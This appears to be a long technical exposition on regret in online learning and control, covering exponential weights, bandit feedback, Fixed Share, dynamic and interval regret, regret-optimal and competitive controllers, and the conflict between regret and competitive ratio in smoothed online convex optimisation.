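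The remaining gap to the upper bound closes as the number of designs N and the run length T grow. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that the luckiest design's advantage approaches √(T ln N / 2), which equals the upper bound. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning* (Orabona and Pal, 2015) proves a version for finite N and T with the same leading constant.

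In this example the regret is entirely due to luck, because the best design in hindsight is just the luckiest of 16, while the agent gets only one try. If each design has a fixed chance of failing and the comparator is the design with the lowest chance, the agent can keep its expected regret below a constant, however long the run lasts, by always playing the design with the fewest failures so far.

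### When the agent sees only its own result

An agent that tries one fix often learns only whether that fix worked. Theorists call this bandit feedback, after the slot machines called one-armed bandits. The algorithm EXP3 handles it by applying exponential weights to estimated losses. It divides the observed loss by the probability of choosing that design, and records zero for every other design. If a design would fail and EXP3 picks it with probability 1/20, it records 20 failures when it picks that design and none the other 19 times out of 20, so the estimate is right on average.

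These estimates fluctuate much more than the true costs, and the second term of the bound grows by a factor of N. The regret is then at most √(2NT ln N). For 16 designs and 10,000 rounds, this is about 942, or 0.094 per round, which is eight times the earlier figure. The missing feedback accounts for a factor of √N, which is 4 here. The remaining factor of 2 comes from a looser inequality, which is needed because Hoeffding's lemma does not apply to estimates that can be far larger than 1.

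Most of this regret is unavoidable. Suppose one design fails 48% of the time and the other 15 fail 50% of the time. An agent that divides its 10,000 rounds evenly tries each design 625 times. Chance alone moves each design's observed failure rate by about two percentage points, so the agent cannot reliably tell which design is best, and missing it adds about 200 failures. In general, an agent cannot find an advantage of order √(N/T) in time, so its regret is at least of order √(NT). A later algorithm, Tsallis-INF, achieves that order.

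With bandit feedback, the regret bound is no longer sublinear in the number of rounds T when the number of designs N grows in proportion to T. An agent with a million designs and 10,000 rounds cannot try each design even once.

### Why full foresight stays out of reach

In the earlier coin-flip example, where a fair coin determines in each round whether A or B works, the expected regret against full foresight is T/2. No agent can do better, because its choice can depend only on earlier flips and its own random numbers, and the new flip is independent of both.

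This is an average over all 2^T sequences of flips, so on at least one of them the agent's expected failures must be T/2 or more. An oblivious adversary that knows the agent's rule can choose that sequence in advance. The proof holds regardless of the agent's intelligence or computing power.

Regret against full foresight still grows linearly when the coin is biased. If A works 90% of the time, the best any agent can do is play A in every round and fail in a tenth of them, which gives a regret of T/10.

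In 10,000 fair flips, the better of the two fixed responses fails about 4,960 times. Of the 5,000 failures that full foresight would have prevented, only about 40 are due to not knowing which response would do better overall, and the rest are due to not knowing the order of the flips.

The bound for exponential weights also stops being sublinear against a full-foresight designer. This designer is equivalent to a fixed-design designer whose class contains every possible sequence of responses. There are 2^T such sequences, so ln N is T ln 2, and √(T ln N / 2) becomes about 0.59T. The bound is sublinear only if ln N grows more slowly than T.

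### A designer who may change a few times

Suppose A works for the first 5,000 rounds and B for the next 5,000. An agent using exponential weights soon settles on A and fails about 30 times in the first half. By then B has 5,000 recorded failures, and the agent won't prefer B until A has almost as many, so it fails about 4,970 times in the second half. Its total is 5,000, the same as for either fixed design, so its regret is almost zero, even though a designer who could switch from A to B after round 5,000 would have had no failures.

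Fixed Share, an algorithm by Herbster and Warmuth, repairs this with one extra step. After each update, the agent takes a small share α of the total probability and spreads it evenly over all N designs:

new probability = (1 − α) × (probability from exponential weights) + α/N.

No design's probability can fall below α/N, so a design that starts to work again can recover quickly. With α = 0.0001 and η = 0.1, B takes about 70 rounds to regain half the probability after the change, and the agent fails about 80 times in the whole run instead of 5,000. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* reaches a similar guarantee by setting a fixed minimum for every probability, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed the two repairs are essentially equivalent.

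Against a designer who changes at most S times, Fixed Share's regret is at most

√((S + 1)T/2 × ln(eNT/(S + 1))).

We can understand this formula by counting. With 16 designs and 10,000 rounds, there are about 10⁴² sequences of designs with at most nine changes. If an agent ran exponential weights with each sequence as a separate design, its bound would be about 700, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of designs. Fixed Share has a slightly higher bound of 731, but it needs only 16 weights.

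| Changes allowed (S) | Bound on excess failures | Per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential weights) | 118 | 0.012 |
| 9 | 731 | 0.07 |
| 99 | 2,047 | 0.20 |
| 999 | 5,511 | 0.55 |

The bound is sublinear as long as S grows more slowly than T. If changes keep arriving at a constant rate, no agent can have sublinear regret. For example, if the run is divided into blocks of 100 rounds and each of the 16 designs again fails according to its own fair coin, the luckiest design in a block fails about 9 fewer times than average. A designer who can switch designs at every block gets that advantage each time, so the agent has about 0.09 more failures per round than the designer, however long the run lasts.

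Fixed Share is also hard to tune in practice because the best values of α and η depend on S. An agent that sets them for one change will have the wrong values if a hundred occur.

### Gradual change

Counting design changes works poorly when the environment drifts, because the best design may change slightly in every round. Dynamic regret is regret against a designer who can change the design in every round. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, limit how much the environment varies instead of how often the designer changes the design. Their variation budget V caps the sum, over the run, of the largest change in any action's expected loss from one round to the next.

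Their comparator, the dynamic oracle, picks the action with the lowest expected cost in every round. This is weaker than full foresight, because the oracle is given the odds but not the outcome of each coin toss. If a coin stays fair throughout, V is zero and the oracle fails half the time, as any other strategy would.

The method they analyse is to run an ordinary fixed-design algorithm and restart it every Δ rounds. Within a block, the agent has low regret against the best fixed design for that block. That design in turn cannot be much worse than the oracle. If expected costs vary by v in total during the block, the design that was best in the first round costs at most 2v more per round than the best one at the time. Adding this up over all blocks gives at most 2ΔV. For N designs with full feedback, the regret is therefore at most about

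(T/Δ) × √(Δ ln N / 2) + 2ΔV.

Short blocks waste effort on relearning, and long blocks keep outdated evidence. The best block length Δ is proportional to (T/V)^(2/3), which gives regret of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3). If one of 16 designs drifts from never failing to always failing over 10,000 rounds, V is 1. The agent should then restart about every 205 rounds, and its regret is at most about 1,240 excess failures, or 0.12 per round. This bound is ten times the bound against a fixed design, even though the environment barely changes from one round to the next.

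*Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) sketches why agents with bandit feedback cannot beat this rate. The adversary divides the run into blocks of H rounds and creates a new best action in each, whose advantage of about 1/√H is too small to detect in H rounds. The agent therefore loses about √H per block, or about T/√H over the whole run. The budget V limits how short the blocks can be, and the shortest blocks it allows give the same rate, V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

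Besbes and colleagues also prove that regret must be linear if V grows in proportion to T, and sublinear regret is possible if V grows more slowly. Their restart schedule uses V, but *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) presents a method that achieves the same rate without requiring V in advance.

If the design is a setting on a continuous scale, theorists can instead measure the distance P that the comparator's settings travel. Zhang and colleagues recount that in 2003 Martin Zinkevich analysed gradient descent, which moves the setting a small step in whichever direction would have lowered the latest loss. His regret bound is of order √T × (1 + P), which stops being sublinear once P reaches √T. A later algorithm, Ader, achieves the best possible order, √(T(1 + P)), by running several copies with different step sizes. Ignoring constant factors,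 for 10,000 rounds and P = 100, Zinkevich's bound is 10,100, more than the number of rounds, and Ader's is about 1,000.

The two ways of measuring change are closely related. *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (2026) shows that a random sequence with few jumps can imitate any smoothly moving comparator, matching its setting on average with limited spread around it. An algorithm that does well against designers who rarely change their settings therefore also does well against those who change them gradually.

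### Every stretch of the run

Average regret can be low over a whole run even if the agent does badly for a long stretch, such as the second half of the run in which A worked and then B. Interval regret reveals this by comparing the agent, on each stretch of consecutive rounds, with the best fixed design for that stretch.

The guarantee has to depend on the length of the stretch. Orabona points out that a single bound covering every stretch in a run of T rounds must be at least of order √T, because the whole run is one of those stretches. For 10,000 rounds that is about 100, which guarantees nothing for stretches of 100 rounds or fewer.

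Fixed Share already does better than this if the agent chooses an interval length in advance. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a regret of at most √((τ/2) × ln(eNτ)) on every interval of up to τ rounds. With 16 designs and τ = 100, the agent has at most about 20 excess failures in any 100 consecutive rounds. Daniely and Mansour (2019), in *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization*, cover all lengths at once. Their agent runs one algorithm for each interval length that is a power of two and combines them. On every interval I, its regret is of order √(|I| log(NT)), where |I| is the number of rounds in I. They also prove that any bound covering every interval must include the extra log T. If we ignore constants, the bound is useful only for intervals longer than log(NT), or about 12 rounds in the running example.

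This also means we don't need to know S, which Fixed Share requires. We can cut the run wherever the designer switches designs, apply the interval bound to each piece and add the results. The total bound is of order √((S + 1)T log(NT)) and holds for every S at the same time.

Researchers widely expected the same reasoning to work for designers who change their settings gradually, so that the best possible interval regret would automatically give the best possible dynamic regret. *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) gives counterexamples. It also gives a repair, which lets the algorithm search beyond the region of permitted settings, with suitably adjusted losses.

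Bandit feedback rules out nearly all interval guarantees. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015) proves that, for any ε above zero, no agent can guarantee regret of order |I|^(1−ε) on every interval, even with extra factors of log T. To notice quickly that a bad option has become good, the agent must try it at least once in every short interval, and those trials add up to more failures over the whole run than the guarantee allows. If the agent tries the option less often, the adversary can make it the best choice between trials without the agent noticing. *Adaptive Regret for Bandits Made Possible* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that observing the losses of two options per round instead of one is enough to restore regret of order √(N|I|), up to logarithmic factors.

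A related argument from economics is that an agent that must do well from every point onwards has to discount its past. In *Dynamic Benchmark Targeting*, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2017) study a decision maker who can abandon a rule at any time and so needs one that always has good prospects. Under their rule, the decision maker judges each benchmark strategy by its results over the last k periods, with k drawn at random each time up to a fixed limit. For a retailer using the rule to choose between two restocking strategies at 5% annual interest, future profits never fall short of the better strategy's by more than 4.3% of the daily profit range.

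### What if the best design is a bad one?

One objection to regret is that the best fixed design may itself be bad. An agent that fails 5,000 times out of 10,000 can have zero regret, as the run with one change shows. Besbes and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses a number x in each of T rounds. The loss per round is x² in the first half and x² − 2x in the second, so the best choice is 0 at first and 1 later. The best fixed choice is 1/2, which is wrong in every round and gives a total loss T/4 higher than switching once from 0 to 1.

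*Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) also argues for a comparator that can change. One of its reasons is that an agent that tracks changes well may still have large regret against the best fixed design. This seems backwards, because such an agent would do at least about as well as any fixed design, and often much better, so its regret would be small or negative. The problem with a fixed comparator is that bad agents can also have low regret against it.

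Allowing changes solves this problem when some design works at any given time but none works throughout. In the run with one change, the fixed-design bound allows the agent about 5,060 failures, because the best fixed design fails 5,000 times. The bound for S = 1 allows about 320, because a designer with one change never fails. But the permitted excess over the designer's failures grows with the number of changes. In the table above, the guarantee allows an agent 0.55 more failures per round than a designer with 999 changes. The most useful guarantee for a given run is the one with the smallest sum of the designer's failures and the permitted excess, which may come from a designer with few changes.

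Regret against every comparator in this section can be zero even when all the designs are bad. If all 16 fail in every round, so does the agent, and its regret is zero against the fixed design, the changing designer and full foresight.

Kim and colleagues measured a milder form of this problem. They split an agent's excess loss into parts, including the regret from choosing badly among the available candidates and the loss from having a restricted set of candidates. The first part can be sublinear while the second grows in proportion to T. They tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, a language model, on Spider, a benchmark of questions that the model answers by writing database queries. When the system could choose only prompts, it had lower regret within its set than when it could choose both prompts and model parameters, but it failed more often because the smaller set left out the stronger combinations.

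Adding designs is therefore often worth the extra regret, at least when the agent learns how every design would have performed. In the running example, going from 16 designs to a million raises the limit on excess failures by 145 over 10,000 rounds, so the larger set is worth using if its best design fails in 150 fewer rounds than the best of the 16. However, the agent must then work out how each of the million designs would have performed in every round, and with bandit feedback it loses the guarantee. Kim and colleagues built all their candidates before the run began, and their algorithm only chose among them. These bounds do not cover an agent that writes a new fix in the middle of a run.

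## How close can a controller come to one that knows every disturbance in advance?

In the previous section, a bad choice raised the loss of one round, and the next round started afresh. A moving machine carries its errors forward. If an automatic pilot responds too weakly to a gust, the aeroplane is still banked when the next gust arrives. For the simplest systems of this kind, control engineers can calculate exactly what foresight is worth. In these systems the next state is

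x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t).

The state x(t) is a list of numbers, such as an aeroplane's speed and pitch. The controller sets the action u(t), and w(t) is the disturbance. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes the effect of the action. The controller has access to both matrices and the state, so only the disturbances are uncertain. The cost of a round is a weighted sum of the squares of the state and the action, so errors and forceful corrections both increase it.

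A causal controller uses only past and present information, and here it must choose the control input u(t) before the disturbance w(t) arrives. A noncausal controller also knows the future disturbances. The best noncausal controller corresponds to the designer who foresaw every failure.

The running example has a single number x as its state, with A = B = 1 and a cost of x² + u² per round. It could describe a boat drifting sideways in a channel. Each round, the boat's new position is its old position plus the helmsman's correction u plus the push of the wind.

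### The noncausal controller

To find the best noncausal controller, we can write the whole run as one equation, x = Fu + Gw, where x, u and w now stand for entire sequences and the matrices F and G contain the effects of every action and disturbance on every later state. With suitable units, the total cost is |Fu + Gw|² + |u|². Goel (2022), in *Regret-Optimal Control*, completes the square in u and obtains

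u = −(I + F\*F)⁻¹F\*Gw,

where F\* is the transpose of F. The best actions are therefore a linear function of the disturbances, although the designer was free to use any function at all. In the example,

u(t) = −0.447 × [w(t) + 0.382 (w(t−1) + w(t+1)) + 0.146 (w(t−2) + w(t+2)) + …].

Past and future disturbances count equally, and each further round of distance multiplies the weight by 0.382. We can also write the same action in terms of the current state:

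u(t) = −0.618 × [x(t) + w(t) + 0.382 w(t+1) + 0.146 w(t+2) + …].

The first term, −0.618x(t), is the action the best causal controller takes when disturbances are random. The remaining terms come from knowing the disturbances in advance. Goel proves, by working backwards from the last round, that the noncausal action splits this way in every linear system.

Suppose the wind pushes once, by 1, in round 0.

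| Round | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noncausal state | −0.04 | −0.11 | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Noncausal action | −0.07 | −0.17 | −0.45 | −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Causal state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Causal action | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.62 | −0.24 | −0.09 |

The noncausal controller moves the boat upwind before the push, so the boat ends up 0.28 from the middle instead of 1. This controller's total cost is 0.447, compared with 1.618 for the causal controller.

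### Four standards for a causal controller

A causal controller cannot be best on every sequence of disturbances, so engineers have to choose a standard. The two classical choices are H2 and H-infinity control. H2 control, which Rudolf Kalman introduced in 1960, minimises the average cost when the disturbances are random, independent and have mean zero. H-infinity control, which George Zames introduced in 1981, assumes that an adversary chooses the disturbances. It minimises the worst-case gain, which is the largest possible ratio of the total cost to the energy of the disturbances (the sum of their squares).

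The other two standards compare the controller with the noncausal one. Goel and Hassibi (2020), in *Regret-optimal control in dynamic environments*, minimise the worst-case regret per unit of disturbance energy. They divide by the energy because doubling every disturbance quadruples every cost, so the regret itself has no upper limit. Goel and Hassibi (2021), in *Competitive Control*, minimise the competitive ratio.

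In the example, we can find the H2 controller by letting Px² be the least possible penalty for bringing the boat back from x if the wind stops. Choosing u adds x² + u² to the penalty this round and moves the boat to x + u, where the least remaining penalty is P(x + u)². The sum is smallest when u = −Px/(1 + P), which gives P = 1 + P/(1 + P). So P is 1.618 and the controller is u = −0.618x. The H-infinity controller is u = −x, which cancels each push in the round after it arrives. The regret-optimal controller is u(t) = −0.618x(t) − 0.276w(t−1), which adds an extra correction for the latest push.

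| Controller | Average cost, random noise | Worst gain | Worst regret per unit of energy | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2, also best ratio | 1.618 | 3.618 | 2.618 | 3.618 |
| H-infinity | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 10 |
| Regret-optimal | 1.818 | 2.371 | 1.371 | 7.854 |
| Noncausal | 0.447 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two kinds of wind account for most of these differences. Against a steady push of 1, these controllers all end up pushing back with −1, but the boat settles in different places. The noncausal controller holds it at 0, for a cost of 1 per round. The H-infinity controller lets it settle at 1, for a cost of 2, and the H2 controller at 1.618, for a cost of 3.618. If the push instead alternates between 1 and −1, the pushes nearly cancel by themselves and strong corrections are wasted. The H-infinity controller still has a cost of 2 per round, while the H2 controller's is 0.724 and the noncausal controller's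 is 0.2.

### Solving for the best regret and the best ratio

The single push shows that no causal controller has a ratio below 3.618 in this example. After a long calm, a causal controller has had nothing to respond to, so the push takes the boat to 1. The cost of bringing it back is at least 1.618, compared with a noncausal cost of 0.447. The H2 controller achieves this ratio, because its cost is exactly 3.618 times the noncausal cost on every sequence of finite energy.

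Sabag, Lale and Hassibi (2022), in *Optimal Competitive-Ratio Control*, prove that the H2 controller has the best possible ratio whenever the state, the action and the disturbance are single numbers. If Q is the weight on the squared state and the weight on the squared action is 1, that ratio is

1 + B²P²(1/Q + P)/(1 + B²P).

For B = Q = 1 and P = 1.618, this is again 3.618. In larger systems the two controllers usually differ.

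The sequence 1, 0.382, 0.146 and so on is harder than the single push when measured by regret. Even if the controller is given the rest of the sequence right after the first push, its total cost is at least 2.307, while the noncausal cost is 0.702. The difference is at least 1.605 and the sequence's energy is 1.171, so the regret per unit of energy is at least 1.371.

Zeev Nehari's 1957 theorem shows that some causal controller stays within this limit on every sequence. A controller's excess cost is the squared size of a weighted difference between its actions and the noncausal ones. The weighted noncausal actions have two parts. One depends on past disturbances, and a causal controller can copy it exactly. The other depends on present and future disturbances, and a causal controller can only approximate it. The theorem gives the smallest possible error in that approximation. In the example,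 the second part gives present and future disturbances the weights 1, 0.382, 0.146 and so on. The smallest error is the sum of the squares of these weights, 1.171, and squaring it gives the regret of 1.371. Sabag and colleagues reduce the competitive ratio to the same kind of problem, which lets them calculate the best ratio for any linear system from the largest eigenvalue of a matrix.

Goel and Hassibi had earlier used a different reduction, to H-infinity control. They ask whether a causal controller can satisfy

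cost < γ² × energy + noncausal cost

on every sequence, for a given number γ. The right-hand side is a sum of squares in the disturbances, so it equals the energy of some other sequence, which they call a synthetic disturbance. They construct it so that a causal controller can compute it from the real disturbances as they arrive. The question is then whether the cost can stay below the energy of the synthetic disturbance, which is an ordinary H-infinity problem in a system with twice as many state variables. Engineers have long had a test for such problems, and repeating it with smaller and smaller values of γ leads to the best controller.

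For the competitive ratio, the right-hand side is γ² times the noncausal cost alone. In the boat example, the synthetic disturbance is then 0.618 × [w(t) + 0.382w(t−1) + 0.146w(t−2) + …], and its energy equals the noncausal cost. For the single push, the energy and the cost are both 0.447.

The results depend heavily on when the controller sees each disturbance. If it saw w(t) just before choosing u(t), the best ratio in the example would fall from 3.618 to 1.382. Sabag and colleagues calculate ratios for controllers that act before seeing the disturbance. Their figures are not comparable with those from Goel and Hassibi's experiments, where the controller sees the disturbance before acting.

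### Helicopters, an airliner and a pendulum

Sabag and colleagues compared the controllers on six standard engineering models, including a hovering twin-engined helicopter with eight state variables and four controls. For the helicopter they found the following, with the worst gain and regret again per unit of energy:

| Controller | Average cost, random noise | Worst gain | Worst regret | Worst ratio |
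|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2 | 32,400 | 1,950,000 | 1,620,000 | 679 |
| H-infinity | 670,000 | 659,000 | 659,000 | 2,670,000 |
| Regret-optimal | 501,000 | 834,000 | 494,000 | 1,960,000 |
| Competitive | 56,600 | 4,260,000 | 3,890,000 | 11.8 |
| Noncausal | 5,160 | 362,000 | 0 | 1 |

The competitive controller cuts the worst ratio from 679 to 11.8, but its average cost is 75% higher than the H2 controller's and its worst gain is more than twice as high. The ratios in the millions come from disturbances that a controller with foresight could handle at almost no cost, so they exaggerate the practical difference. Even so, the H-infinity controller's average cost is 20 times the H2 controller's.

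In simulated flights with 30 trials each, the ranking depended on how fast the disturbance oscillated. The H-infinity controller did best against a very slow oscillation chosen to be the worst for the competitive controller. The regret-optimal controller did best at about twice that frequency, and the competitive controller did best by a wide margin when the disturbance oscillated fast. On a model of a car's gas turbine, the competitive controller had a worst ratio of 2.86. The H2 and H-infinity controllers were close, at 3.09 and 3.16, but the regret-optimal controller's worst ratio was 82,000.

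Goel and Hassibi tested their competitive controller on a linear model of a Boeing 747 in level flight at 40,000 feet, with one action per second. Its cost is at most 1.77 times the noncausal cost. The H2 controller's ratio is 2.8, and the H-infinity controller's reaches 43.3 at some frequencies.

Goel's thesis simulates an object pushed along a line, with ten actions per second. When the push alternated between 1 and −1, the regret-optimal and H-infinity controllers had several hundred times the competitive controller's cost. When the push wandered slowly, as the running sum of random numbers, the regret-optimal controller's cost was only about 1.25 times the noncausal cost, while the competitive controller's was about 2.7 times. Goel also designed a controller whose regret depends on how much the disturbance changes from round to round, not on its energy. It has no regret against a constant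 push, but for changing pushes it has only a very weak guarantee, that its regret is at most 874,000 times the sum of the squared changes.

These results suggest choosing the competitive controller when small, fast disturbances are common and the regret-optimal one when large, persistent disturbances cause most of the damage. Neither choice is safe if the model is wrong. Goel also simulated an inverted pendulum, which is nonlinear, by repeatedly calculating the best action for a linear approximation around the current position. Under a slowly wandering push, the noncausal controller had the highest average cost over ten trials, more than 400 times the H-infinity controller's. It was given every disturbance in advance, but it planned its actions for the linear approximation instead of the pendulum's actual nonlinear dynamics.

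### Learning the controller during the run

All the controllers so far keep the rule their designer calculated beforehand. In online nonstochastic control, the agent revises its rule during the run. An adversary chooses the disturbances and often the cost functions. The agent tries to do nearly as well as the rule in some class that would have done best in hindsight.

The obvious class of controllers is linear feedback, u = −kx in the boat example, but adjusting k step by step can fail. Suppose the wind pushes by 1 and then by −1, and only the boat's position one round later counts toward the cost. That position is −k(1 − k), so the cost is k²(1 − k)², which is zero at k = 0 and k = 1 but positive in between. An agent that adjusts k in small steps to reduce the cost ends up at 0 or 1, depending on where it started. A cost with a hump like this is not convex, and the methods behind the regret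 bounds of the previous section generally need convexity.

In 2019, Naman Agarwal and colleagues avoided the problem with disturbance-action policies. These combine a fixed stabilising rule K with adjustable weights on the last H disturbances:

u(t) = Kx(t) + M₁w(t−1) + M₂w(t−2) + … + M_H w(t−H).

The agent knows the system, so it can work out each past disturbance by comparing the state that it expected with the state that it reached. In the example, with K = −1, the next position is

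x(t+1) = w(t) + M₁w(t−1) + … + M_H w(t−H).

The position and the action are both linear in the weights. The cost is convex in the position and action, so it is also convex in the weights, and any downhill path leads to the weights with the lowest cost.

This change of class loses little. The weights 0.382, 0.146, 0.056 and so on reproduce u = −0.618x, and with ten weights the first one left out is only 0.00003. Weights like these can reproduce every stabilising linear rule, although rules that settle slowly need more of them. Some disturbance-action policies also do better than linear feedback. With M₁ = −1 and no other weights, the boat stays exactly in the middle under a constant push, as it does with full foresight.

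After each round, the agent calculates the loss its current weights would have produced if it had used them throughout the last H rounds, then adjusts them slightly to reduce that loss. Its actual loss differs slightly because earlier weights produced the current state. With a step size of about 1/√T, this difference and the regret from learning each add up to order √T over T rounds. The comparison is policy regret, because the best fixed policy is judged on the states it would have produced itself. Those states are easy to calculate as long as the disturbances do not depend on the agent's actions.

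According to Goel and Hassibi's 2020 paper, Agarwal and colleagues proved the √T regret bound, and a year later Dylan Foster and Max Simchowitz lowered it to order log T for quadratic costs. Low regret against disturbance-action policies also implies low regret against the best stabilising linear rule. Goel's thesis shows that this class of policies also contains a close copy of the competitive controller, so it is possible to seek low regret and a good competitive ratio together.

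Hebbar, Hutchinson and colleagues (2026), in *Steady-state Based Approach to Online Non-stochastic Control*, use a different comparator, an idealised designer who holds the system at the best single steady state from the first round on. The cost may be any smooth convex function of the state and may change every round, as when a machine's target keeps moving. The permitted steady states are those that some stabilising rule of the form u = −Kx + v can maintain, with a limit on the size of v. These states need not form a convex set, so the agent cannot rely on gradient descent. Instead, it adds a random term to the past costs, picks the steady state with the lowest total, and keeps the corresponding rule for a batch of rounds before choosing again. Without the batches, switching between rules could make the system unstable, even though each rule is stable on its own.

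Hebbar and colleagues prove an expected regret of order √T for every known linear system that some linear rule can stabilise. Their comparator is stronger than an earlier one that was limited to steady states under a constant input, but the difference may be smaller than it seems. At a steady state the feedback term −Kx is also constant, so feedback adds new steady states only because the limit applies to the other term, v, and not to the whole input.

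### What no causal controller can do

None of these learning results brings the agent's average cost down to the noncausal cost. Goel proves that when the disturbances are independent random noise, every causal controller's expected regret against the noncausal controller grows in proportion to T. The noncausal controller's expected cost doesn't depend on which causal controller we compare it with, so the H2 controller, which has the lowest expected cost of any causal controller, also has the least expected regret. Goel then calculates the average costs of the H2 and noncausal controllers and shows that there is a gap between them. In the boat example the gap is 1.618 − 0.447 = 1.171 per round, or about 11,700 over 10,000 rounds. The proof covers nonlinear controllers and controllers that learn.

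An older result describes the limit frequency by frequency. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, published it in the 1940s in his work on feedback amplifiers. For a disturbance that oscillates at frequency ω, let S(ω) be the size of the state's oscillation with feedback, divided by its size without. A value below 1 means that feedback suppresses the disturbance, and a value above 1 means that it amplifies it. For a fixed linear causal controller that keeps the boat under control, Bode's sensitivity integral, in its version for systems that act in rounds, is

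average of ln S(ω) over all frequencies = 0.

The geometric mean of S is therefore exactly 1, so a controller that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. The controller u = −x suppresses slow disturbances but doubles the boat's swing when the push alternates every round. The gentler u = −0.618x suppresses slow disturbances less but raises the swing under that alternating push by only 45%. If a system is unstable without control, the mean is above 1, and for a state that doubles every round, it is 2.

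The noncausal controller is not subject to this limit. In the boat example, its S is at most 0.8 at every frequency, and the geometric mean is 0.382.

Within the limit set by Bode's integral, a causal controller can still do very well against disturbances that stay in a narrow range of frequencies. The weight M₁ = −1 removes the effect of a constant push entirely, but it makes an alternating push swing the boat four times as far as it would with no control. An agent that learns can move the suppression to the frequencies where the disturbances are. Independent random noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so amplification at any frequency does harm.

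## Can one agent have both a constant ratio and vanishing average regret?

So far, few agents have had both a constant competitive ratio and sublinear regret. An agent with both would do no worse on average than the best fixed design, and its loss would never exceed a constant multiple of the full-foresight designer's.

Researchers have studied this combination mainly in smoothed online convex optimisation. In each round t, the agent picks a setting x_t from a convex region, such as the numbers between 0 and 1. Its cost for the round is

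f_t(x_t) + |x_t − x_{t−1}|,

where f_t is a convex function that can change every round, and the second term charges for moving from the last setting. Much of the interest came from data centres, where x_t is the number of servers switched on, f_t covers energy and delays, and starting or stopping a server has its own cost. The problem resembles a metrical task system with a continuous range of states.

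Suppose an agent splits its work between designs A and B, and x is the share that B handles. B is faulty in odd rounds, when the loss is 20x, and A is faulty in even rounds, when the loss is 20(1 − x). Moving all the work from one design to the other adds a loss of 1. Any fixed split loses 10 per round on average, while a designer who moves all the work every round loses 1. An agent that settles on a fixed split therefore has no regret against the best fixed split, but its loss is 10 times the designer's. To lower that ratio, the agent has to move work each time the faulty design changes.

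Andrew, Barman and colleagues (2015), in *A Tale of Two Metrics*, observed that each existing algorithm did well on only one of the two measures. Gradient descent with steps that shrink like 1/√t moves a total distance of order √T, so its regret is still of order √T when movement is counted, but its ratio has no upper limit. Lazy Capacity Provisioning, an algorithm for data centres, has a ratio of 3 but linear regret.

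### The impossibility theorem

Andrew and colleagues prove that no algorithm, deterministic or randomised, can guarantee both sublinear regret and a constant competitive ratio. This holds even if every cost is linear and the algorithm chooses only a single number.

The proof depends on when the agent sees the cost. Regret usually assumes that the agent chooses its setting before it sees the round's cost, while the ratio for these problems usually assumes that it sees the cost first. Andrew and colleagues apply both conventions to the same list of settings. They therefore evaluate the setting that the agent chooses between the faults of rounds 1 and 2 using round 2's cost for regret and round 1's cost for the ratio.

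In the example, the costs of any setting x in two neighbouring rounds add up to 20x + 20(1 − x) = 20. So whatever the agent does, its total cost as counted for regret and its total cost as counted for the ratio add up to 20T, leaving aside movement and the ends of the run. A fixed split costs 10T, so an agent with sublinear regret must keep the first total to about 10T or less. The second total is then at least about 10T, compared with T for the designer who moves every round, so the ratio is at least about 10. An agent that chases each fault gets the ratio down to 1, but each of its settings is wrong for the next round, so its regret is 10 per round.

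If the slope is a instead of 20, sublinear regret forces the ratio up to about a/2, so no constant works for every slope. Randomising doesn't help, because the costs are linear and the same sum holds for averages. Foresight wouldn't help either, because the faults follow a fixed pattern that the agent could know in advance, and the sum holds for every possible list of settings. The conflict in this proof arises because the ratio and the regret count the costs of the same settings differently.

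The ratio is still high if the agent must choose before seeing the cost under both measures. An adversary can then always put the fault in the design with the larger expected share of the work, so the agent's cost is at least 10 per round on average. The designer moves at most once per round, at a cost of 1. With steeper costs, a constant ratio is impossible even for an agent that ignores regret.

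### A near miss in one dimension

Andrew and colleagues also found an algorithm that comes close to both guarantees when the setting is a single number. The algorithm, Randomly Biased Greedy, multiplies the movement cost by θ, which is at least 1, when it plans. Like the work function algorithm for servers, it calculates w(x), the lowest possible cost so far of ending at x, but with this larger movement cost. It then picks the x that minimises w(x) + rθx, where r is a random number between −1 and 1 that it draws once, before the run.

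Let O be the full-foresight designer's cost at the inflated price. The proof bounds the agent's expected cost excluding movement by O, and its expected movement by O/θ. Since O is at most θ times the true optimum, the agent's ratio is at most θ(1 + 1/θ) = 1 + θ.

O is also at most the cost of the best fixed setting plus the inflated cost of one move. Acting before seeing the cost adds at most the slope times the distance moved, which is of order T/θ. The regret is therefore of order T/θ or θ, whichever is larger.

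Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors, θ = 10 gives a ratio of 11 and regret of about 1,000, or 0.1 per round. Raising θ to 100 lowers the regret to about 100 but raises the ratio to 101. With a fixed θ, some average regret remains however large T is. If θ grows with T, the average regret vanishes but the ratio grows without limit, though it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

### Seeing the fault first

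In the example, the conflict disappears if the agent sees each fault before responding under both measures. Zhang and colleagues study an agent that always moves to the setting with the lowest cost, ignoring the cost of moving. If every cost rises by at least s per unit of distance from its minimum, this agent's ratio is at most 2/s when s is below 2, and 1 when s is 2 or more. Here s is 20, so the agent does as well as the full-foresight designer. Its regret is at most 1, the cost of moving once to the best fixed split.

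Both guarantees are harder to achieve when the penalty for faults is small compared with the penalty for movement. With a slope of 1/2, chasing the alternating faults incurs a penalty of 1 per round and a fixed split incurs 1/4, so the chasing agent has a ratio of 4 and a regret of 0.75 per round. To do better, it can combine a competitive method with a low-regret method.

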